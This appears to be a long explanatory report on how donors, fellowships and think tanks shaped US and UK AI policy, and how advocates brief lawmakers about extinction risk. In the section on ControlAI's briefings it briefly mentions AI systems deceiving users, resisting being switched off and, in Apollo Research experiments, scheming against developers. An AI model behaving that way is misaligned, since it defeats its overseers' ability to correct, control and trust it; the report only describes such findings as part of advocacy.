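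Most fellows stay in the field. When Horizon had placed about 50 people, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. According to a later call for applicants on the job site Rise, more than 90% of alumni had moved into full-time roles. These figures come from Horizon and from Founders Pledge, an adviser that recommends Horizon to donors, but the trend is plausible because Horizon selects people who want such careers. That selection also makes it impossible to tell from the figures how many would have gone into government anyway.

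On paper, Horizon's income has also spread beyond its first donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grant-makers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor pays money into an account and recommends where it should go. The public filings name the account's manager but not the donor, so they don't show who originally gave nearly half of the recorded money.

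### The legal basis for outside salaries

Federal agencies can take in outside experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress meant the act to strengthen state and local government. As GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989) explained, agencies first used it mainly to send their own people out to the states, but from 1975 they used it mainly to bring in staff from colleges and universities. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.)

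The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, sets out the current rules in its guidance *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The agency and the expert's employer sign a written agreement, which does not need OPM's approval. An assignment can last two years and may be extended for two more. The two sides negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. Some non-profits qualify as employers if an agency certifies them, and that certification is permanent and can be used across the government.

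Federal conflict-of-interest law bars people on these assignments from taking part in matters in which they, or an organisation they are connected with, have a financial interest. That rule fits the dispute over AI fellows poorly, because critics often object to a donor's belief that AI could cause human extinction, which is not a financial interest.

Part of the guidance also conflicts with Horizon's stated aim of starting people on careers in public service. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on these assignments, and says the programme is not a means of changing careers. This affects only the fellows whom agencies take in under the act, and Horizon also places people in think tanks and in Congress.

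Congress has separate rules, although Bordelon and the Washington Examiner both described the act as covering fellows on Capitol Hill. House members generally may not accept congressional work that an outside body pays for. The House Ethics Committee allows an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and do not give "undue advantage to special interest groups". It is unclear whether a fellowship meets the first condition when the office values the fellow as its AI expert, and critics of Horizon would also question whether it meets the second. Senate offices may also take fellows paid by outside bodies, but must report who pays them.

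### Other programmes

Horizon follows an older model. When Bordelon asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The AAAS has placed scientists and engineers in Congress since 1973, and later began placing them in agencies too. It draws on every field of science, and other scientific societies pay for many of its congressional fellows. TechCongress placed its first fellows in 2016 and sends people with technical backgrounds to Congress only.

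Unlike both older programmes, Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology, also places fellows at think tanks, and started with one donor who held strong views on the policy in question. But the older programmes also take money from interested parties. In 2023 the AAAS placed a special group of AI fellows in Senate offices with support from companies that included Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Those companies stood to gain or lose from AI bills far more directly than Horizon's donors did.

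The executive branch also had a precedent. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy group EPIC, described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. One of them became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the personnel act.

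### Think tanks as go-betweens

A fellow works on whatever the host office needs that week. Think-tank researchers have more freedom. They can choose a subject, publish on it for years, testify as experts and send proposals to many offices at once. Open Philanthropy spent much more on think tanks than on its first fellows, as its grant pages and Bordelon's reporting show:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
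|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Founding the centre | Bordelon |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Continued support | Bordelon |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI | Bordelon |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Bordelon |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
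| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and research fund | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* also lists $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The gifts to RAND in 2023 alone add up to $26 million. Press reports and politicians have usually given totals of $15 million or $16 million because each left out one of the three gifts.

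CSET depended almost completely on this money. A spokeswoman said Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor in 2023, but that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing. RAND, one of America's oldest and largest policy research organisations, earns several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government contracts, so the gifts were a small part of its income. The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, received several smaller grants, including one in 2020 specifically for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. A spokeswoman said the centre took no institutional positions on policy.

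The gifts to RAND were unusual because its president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money at his discretion. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his earlier work on technology and security. It was paying for his judgement, and it already had a good idea of his views.

RAND's researchers also dealt with officials outside of published reports. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there who had worked in the White House with Matheny, wrote a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He told other policy groups by email that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed to Bordelon that Alstott had sent the email and said he wanted privacy because the text was unfinished. Staffers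 may well have found the draft useful, since congressional offices regularly ask visitors for legislative text, but nobody outside the exchange could check or dispute it.

On 19 September 2023, Alstott and CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI, including its possible use in making biological weapons. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

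### One career

Jason Matheny has worked at nearly every kind of organization in this network. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied his testimony to a House committee, lists early jobs at Oxford University and the World Bank. He later directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American spy agencies. According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. He then became the founding director of CSET.

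From March 2021 to June 2022 he held several senior technology and national security posts in the Biden White House. He began leading RAND in July 2022. In September 2023 he became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time.

Colleagues often moved with him or after him. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, Alstott went from the White House to RAND, and RAND hosts Horizon fellows. A staffer who asked a fellow, a CSET researcher and a RAND researcher for separate opinions might therefore have consulted three people with the same former boss and the same donor. They could disagree, and some did, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected experts.

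Before CSET opened, Matheny had run an intelligence research agency, and Congress had picked him for its AI commission. He already had his views and his access when Open Philanthropy gave him more people and money to work with, so his career does not show that the donor got him into government.

### Who drafted the 2023 executive order?

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to develop safety standards. It also required companies to tell the government about the training and testing of the most powerful models, defined mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. The accusation that RAND wrote this section is the most specific claim anyone has made about the network's influence on American policy.

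RAND admits to some involvement in the order. At an internal meeting shortly before the signing, Matheny said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. After Politico asked about RAND's role that December, a spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions.

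Politico's December article reported a larger role for RAND. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, based much of a 13 September 2024 letter to Matheny on that article. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited Politico's finding that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. If that is right, RAND did more than make recommendations. But White House officials could have cut, rewritten or ignored any of the text, and no published draft shows how much of it survived.

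Cruz also pointed to the order's contents, where he found all six policy recommendations that Alstott had made to the Senate in September. Alstott testified about six weeks before Biden signed the order, so his ideas may have gone into it. But he may equally have recommended measures he knew officials were already planning, or he and the officials may have drawn on the same discussions. In July, for example, the White House had announced that leading AI companies had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. The match would probably look much the same whether RAND drafted the text or only advised on it.

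The order also left out the licensing requirement that Alstott had presented to 40 congressional staffers in April. Even if RAND supplied the draft, someone still decided that companies would have to report on their most powerful models but not get a licence.

Parts of Cruz's letter are wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. It has never been that, though it gave OpenAI a grant and its main donor invested in Anthropic. He also described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's trust, but Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. In much of the rest of the letter, he accuses RAND of helping the administration censor social media, which has no bearing on who drafted section 4.

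Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on documents that came out in April 2026 through freedom-of-information requests to establish how Matheny had used the personnel act to bring Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, into the White House. Georgetown University went on paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, but he kept his job at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded and could return to it.

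Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Semafor described him as a main architect of the limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts.

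The documents establish how Buchanan was hired and who paid him. They do not show that RAND drafted the executive order or that a donor told anyone what to write. The newspaper suggested that he had pursued policies Anthropic wanted, but its evidence that Anthropic wanted them is a letter written in 2025, more than two years after the first chip controls. As the newspaper concedes in the same article, donors often support people who already agree with them.

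### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He also said they should not draft bills or educate members of Congress on subjects where their backers could gain. In his view, Horizon let the AI industry insert "its staffers into Congress".

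The links between the donors and the companies are close:

- Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016.
- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021.
- Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive.
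- Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was on Anthropic's board in October 2023. That month's $10.5 million gift to RAND went ahead on his recommendation.

Levine replied that the grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic, and that the idea of a profit motive was "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer addresses the suspicion that he was trying to enrich himself, but it also means his charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

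Whether the companies would have gained from the policies is less clear than either side suggests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench them. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare everyone else. Both effects are possible. Small developers escape such rules while they stay small, but one that wants to challenge the leaders has to pay for compliance when it can least afford to. The companies also disagreed with each other. Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

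The complaint about attention can hold even if nobody profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. If the people advising Congress used that chance on what he called "speculative science fiction", they would leave out the bias and other harms of systems already in use. He said Open Philanthropy was copying Schmidt, "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". Raji similarly feared policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate".

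Hiday replied for RAND that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. He said RAND's rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings. Zwetsloot said that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Horizon's policy was to refuse money from donors who wanted the fellowship to produce specific policies. Some fellows have since published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

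In August 2022, while it still housed the fellowship, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's website no longer included that wording. Requiring a shared interest is less restrictive than requiring a shared opinion, but it still affects who applies. A donor can influence policy by paying for experts on some subjects and not others, even if it never instructs them.

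Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions, but would not say whether its fellow was helping with the senator's plan to license AI. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

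Both sides accept that Congress and the agencies lack technical staff. Zwetsloot said he wanted government to employ enough of its own experts that programmes like his would "no longer be necessary", partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

### What disclosure would settle

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy. He compared this to a pro-Israel lobby using a separate foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

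How much the public can learn about a fellow's pay depends on where the fellow works. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* require a supervisor to report who pays a fellow and how much. The supervisor must report this when the fellow starts, every quarter after that, and when the fellow leaves. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) instructs offices to file the forms with the Senate's Office of Public Records. The House has no similar rule, according to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. The Senate form requires the source of the fellow's pay, which for a Horizon fellow is Horizon, so a reader would still have to find out who funds Horizon.

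Less is known about the agencies. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined four of them and found that people on outside assignments made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce. It also found that OPM did not know how often the government as a whole used the programme. GAO recommended that OPM collect complete data, and OPM refused.

Cruz tried to fill that gap in July 2024. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he noted that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days of Biden's order but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that fellows paid by outside groups had done the rest of the work, though he also mentioned other possible explanations, such as agencies pausing other projects or giving existing staff extra duties. He sent similar letters to three other bodies and asked for the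 names, duties and agreements of everyone on such an assignment. Later that year he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents before lobbying on American AI policy.

A public register of fellows, listing their employers, duties and original donors, would show how many there are and who funds them. It would show whether Horizon still depends on money from Moskovitz and Tuna, a question Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked him. Staffers could also see when two experts who seemed independent had the same backer. But a register could not show whether a fellow had changed a bill, or whether a senator would have wanted the same bill without one. For the executive order, comparing RAND's drafts with the final text, and knowing when officials asked for those drafts,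 would help show how much RAND influenced it. Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone at RAND who had worked on or advised on the order.

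## What happens when an advocate briefs a lawmaker?

Unlike a fellow, who can talk to the rest of the office every day, an outside advocate has to ask for a meeting and may get 45 minutes. Two advocates have described their meetings in detail, from the first email to the follow-up. Akash Wasil, who posts on LessWrong as Orpheus, is the visitor from the Center for AI Safety who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Both wrote mainly for people who might do the same work, and they describe their mistakes freely. But they also judged their own success, and ControlAI uses its results to appeal for donations.

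### Getting the meeting

Wasil had little policy experience. He was helping CAIS respond to the Commerce Department's questions about AI accountability, and wondered what officials would think of his proposals. Orpheus and hath recount that he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance and found that hardly anyone in the field had talked to a congressional staffer. Most thought the work was important but weren't sure how to do it. Several urged him to go, while one fairly prominent figure told him not to, worried that a clumsy visitor could do harm. The trip was his own idea, and CAIS approved it.

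He sent technology policy staffers a short mass email that introduced CAIS in a line or two and mentioned the reply he was writing. The number of answers impressed him, and he doubted he could have arranged as many meetings on any other subject.

García Martínez and her colleagues had no contacts in Parliament either. She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others without an introduction. More accepted than she expected. She followed up relentlessly, because she thought a reply often depended on her message being at the top of someone's inbox at the right moment, and she tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague to see next.

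In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. MPs made up 42% of the sample, which is about 59 of the 650 in the House of Commons. Members of the House of Lords made up 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures made up 22%.

She met the lawmakers themselves in 126 of the 140 briefings. Wasil mostly met staffers, who introduced him to the only two members of Congress he met. British MPs have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so they often have nobody to send in their place. An advocate who wants a statement signed can get a lawmaker's agreement on the spot, but a legislative assistant can only promise to pass the request on.

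### Inside the meeting

García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for a task such as writing a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!"

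Some congressional offices still knew little about AI in early 2025. García Martínez quotes Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. Green-Lowe said that in February he met a House member who did not know that people cannot simply look inside a large language model and read how it works. Two months later, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre was.

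Wasil began by asking whether staffers had questions or wanted to hear about his work. They usually wanted him to go first. He said he was focusing on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused. Some staffers then asked about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. After 30 May he could also point to the one-sentence CAIS statement on extinction, which he had helped to draft before he left for Washington. He later guessed that his part in it had mattered over a hundred times more than many other things he did.

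Wasil had expected ridicule but met very little. Some staffers said they were already worried about something like Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, but they seldom had a plan to address it. Many were glad that somebody else was thinking about extinction, and did not expect to work on it themselves or expect the lawmakers they worked for to do so. Wasil thought his main effect was to move AI risk up a long list of priorities.

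García Martínez has a more fixed routine. She opens by quoting the CAIS statement. If she claimed herself that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. She then hands over the list of signatories, explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, points out the heads of the leading AI companies, and waits while the parliamentarian reads. Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates is there. She then says that she too was surprised to see the makers of the technology on the list, and wondered what was worrying them.

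Her explanation starts from the phrase "AI is grown, not built", a point that Bourgon also made to the Senate. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer has programmed it to do so. She prefers short phrases because lawmakers who take a public position will later have to defend it without her. She cites experiments by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which models schemed against their developers' intentions, to show that the danger is more than theoretical. She also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned. In it, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

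The argument for regulation goes by analogy with other industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies have to run trials in several phases, and regulators have to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. García Martínez sets it out like this:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
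3. AI should therefore have to meet strict safety standards too.

As she notes, an opponent has to attack the comparison or argue that the other industries' standards are excessive. The comparison is easier to attack, because engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has an agreed test that would prove an advanced AI system safe. A campaigner could reply that this is a reason not to build such a system, to which a company would reply that a rule nobody can satisfy amounts to a ban.

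Parliamentarians also raise objections. Some suspect that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is good evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. Others are fatalistic and ask how governments could manage something this powerful when they cannot even get videos of suicides off the internet. She replies that this is why governments should act before companies release the technology.

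### What the office asks for

Wasil had no draft bill to give the staffers who asked for one. García Martínez faced a similar request when a parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions the available steps much earlier in the conversation. A single backbencher cannot regulate an industry, but ControlAI's supporters have asked ministers questions, spoken in debates and written newspaper articles.

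Advocates have since drafted several bills and treaties. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists the Center for AI Policy's Responsible AI Act, a ControlAI draft and a treaty from MIRI. It also shows how much a bill's wording can matter. Some American bills would have the government license independent bodies to evaluate AI systems, and people involved in the drafting suggested conditions to ethanelasky that might exclude METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known testing organisations. One condition would admit only for-profit companies, and another would bar evaluators from taking money from funders with links to AI companies. Neither condition was in a published bill, so the only evidence for them is ethanelasky's word. Still, an advocate who asks only for independent testing will have no say in such choices.

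When the reply to the Commerce Department was finished, Wasil sent it to everyone he had met, with a personal note if the meeting had gone especially well. A minority of staffers then sent him questions, introduced him to colleagues or asked for help with proposals. He believed most of the trip's value came from finding these people. He made about four strong allies, or roughly one for every fifteen meetings.

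### What a signature measures

García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, so she discounts praise and looks for actions, mainly a signature on ControlAI's campaign statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says specialised AI systems benefit science, medicine and public services, but superintelligent ones "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

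By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the statement. The rate for British lawmakers had risen to about one in two, according to a report ControlAI's founder posted in March 2026 (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI has since used the same method in other countries.

| Country | Period | People briefed | Public support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Late 2024 to May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
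| UK | December 2024 to January 2026 | Most of a total of over 200 parliamentarians in several countries | Over 110 supporters, about 1 in 2 of those briefed | Andrea |
| Canada | July 2025 to November 2026 | Over 135 parliamentarians | Over 40 supporters | Ishual |
| US | Since mid-2025 | Over 100 members of Congress and staff | No figure | ControlAI |

The Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). Ishual, a former safety scientist in Bengio's research group, runs ControlAI's work in Canada almost alone. He has personally briefed nearly a third of the Canadian parliament, each time for at least half an hour. His supporters equal about 30% of the people he briefed, though the Canadian statement had been public for only about five months.

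These results are impressive for an organisation with fewer than 15 staff. They show that many lawmakers will sign a statement containing the word "extinction" after an hour or less with a stranger. But the support rate doesn't measure how many lawmakers the briefing persuaded.

Lawmakers who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more worried about AI, or at least more curious, than those who ignore the email. García Martínez also started with people who had shown an interest. She does not say how many turned her down or never replied, so the rate applies only to those who agreed to meet.

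Lawmakers also risk fairly little by signing. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, and anyone can confirm that they said it. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it promised, and a peer never faces an election. Signing doesn't oblige anyone to vote for anything. García Martínez accurately describes signatories as having "acknowledged the concern" that AI could cause extinction, but lawmakers can do that without sharing the concern.

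Each new supporter also took fewer briefings to win as the campaign grew. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. If the rates of one in three and one in two are both running totals, more than half of the lawmakers briefed after May 2025 must have signed, unless many of those briefed earlier signed later. The pitch may have improved, but a longer list of colleagues would have raised the rate even without a better pitch.

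Lawmakers were also hearing about AI from other people. By January 2026, over 30,000 people in Britain and the US had used ControlAI's online tools to send their representatives more than 160,000 messages. García Martínez herself mentions two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. In the US, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported that dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI after years of limited action. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading, and Amram checked the senators more carefully than the House members. ControlAI had briefed people in Congress during the same period, as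 had many others.

ControlAI had no comparison group, so its results do not show how much the briefings added. Some lawmakers would surely have signed the statement without a briefing. ControlAI could have measured the difference by choosing half of its willing lawmakers at random, sending them only the statement, and comparing how many signed in each half. It understandably did not, since a campaign that thinks the world is in danger has little reason to leave half its audience unbriefed.

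A more demanding request came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence in Britain and seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI published the letter three days after the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill for such a ban. Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The campaign had brought its subject to Parliament within two years, but it had not persuaded the ministers who decide which bills get parliamentary time.

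### How plainly should an advocate speak?

Advocates who believe AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to say so in the first meeting. Some prefer to start with familiar dangers, such as terrorism, biological weapons and hacking. Officials already have colleagues, budgets and laws for these, so a visitor who talks about them seems to have a normal policy concern. A visitor who sounds like a crank may not get a second meeting, and could make the office wary of the next person who calls about AI.

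Wasil mostly took the cautious approach. He mentioned loss of control, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, but as part of a longer list of dangers, and he rarely made them his main point. Looking back, he said he would probably emphasise them more. He thought the culture of AI policy in Washington discouraged him and his peers from saying what they believed. He accepted that some people there would lose influence if they were completely direct, but thought the culture was too cautious and had slowed the work considerably.

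In a later comment on the dialogue, Wasil added a stronger reason for being direct. By then, officials in Washington had accepted that AI mattered for national security. He said the United States usually responds to a dangerous new technology by trying to develop it first, because the main threat is an adversary doing so. He thought this approach fails for AI mainly because developers might be unable to control what they build. An official who has heard about terrorists and China but not about this risk could reasonably conclude that American companies should go faster. Wasil now wanted advocates to explain misalignment clearly and bring specific proposals. He also advised them to argue from American interests, since appeals to "humanity" carry less weight with American officials.

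Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes the most forceful case for directness. He and Yudkowsky published a book in September 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against leading with other issues:

- Listeners are good at noticing when someone is arguing for one thing because of another, and will stop trusting that person.
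- Officials have responded better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes and similar problems.
- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop companies from building a superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the one that matters most.

Soares offers some experience that bears on the second reason. At one dinner, guests who worried about AI said only that it might help terrorists or a hostile state. An elected official replied that he worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged him. But one dinner does not show how many officials share his worry, and friends have suggested to Soares that politicians may simply tell their supporters what they want to hear.

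Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, reports that he and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would yet do so publicly.

California's failed bill SB 1047 shows how hard it is to settle the dispute from experience. In Soares's summary, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concluded that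 the bill was too mild, since people who really expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. He admits that he and his friend each took the outcome as confirming what they already thought. The friend was later surprised by how well the book was received, but pointed out that the plain speaking that worked in 2025 might still have failed in 2023.

Some people who replied to Soares agreed that advocates should not sound ashamed of their views, but disliked his suggestion that they present the danger as obvious. One argued that a listener new to the subject may feel foolish for asking questions, or decide that the speaker is an ideologue. Soares answered that he did not want anyone to fake certainty.

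ControlAI's campaign is the best evidence that directness can work. Staffers and MPs told García Martínez early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. Her method is still less blunt than the one Soares recommends. She relies on the authority of famous scientists before making any claim of her own, and explains how AI systems work before she brings up superintelligence. ControlAI was direct about the danger from the start, but it first asked for "binding regulation" and moved on to a prohibition, its preferred remedy, as parliamentarians became more familiar with the subject.

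The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was open about catastrophic risk from the start and tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its main proposal was a licensing system with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. By its own count, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in about two years and got three offices to accept its changes to draft bills. In 2025 Green-Lowe, its executive director, announced that the usual donors would not fund it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless someone else did. He feared that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates, but CAIP did not get the money and closed.

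CAIP's closure does not settle whether directness works with lawmakers. Its supporters can blame timid donors, since some funders did worry that advocacy might make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, but former staff also blamed CAIP's own hiring mistakes and disagreements over its direction. Critics can argue that CAIP had little to show for 400 meetings, but Congress passes few bills of any kind, so two years without a licensing law would have been the likely result with or without a direct approach. CAIP's record is also an imperfect test of warning lawmakers about catastrophe, because it held events for staffers on education, jobs and cybersecurity too. The closure does show that a frank advocate has to persuade donors as well as lawmakers.

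### Companies and live demonstrations

AI companies can give Congress a look at systems the public has not seen, which a campaigner cannot do. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The companies discussed new models that were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and what these meant for services such as power and water. OpenAI had held several briefings for House and Senate committees that week and another for the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff. These briefings are part of a continuing relationship, whereas Wasil had to introduce himself to each office by email.

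The following month, Anthropic executives showed committee members how the company's Mythos model found and reasoned about software flaws. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) based its account on two unnamed people. One, a committee aide, said the demonstration had reinforced how urgent it was to give federal agencies access to the most advanced American models. The aide may well be right, since defenders can use such a model to find flaws before attackers do. Such access would also benefit Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department over being labelled a supply chain risk. Members asked whether that dispute was affecting agencies' access to AI models, so at least some of them were aware of the company's interest.

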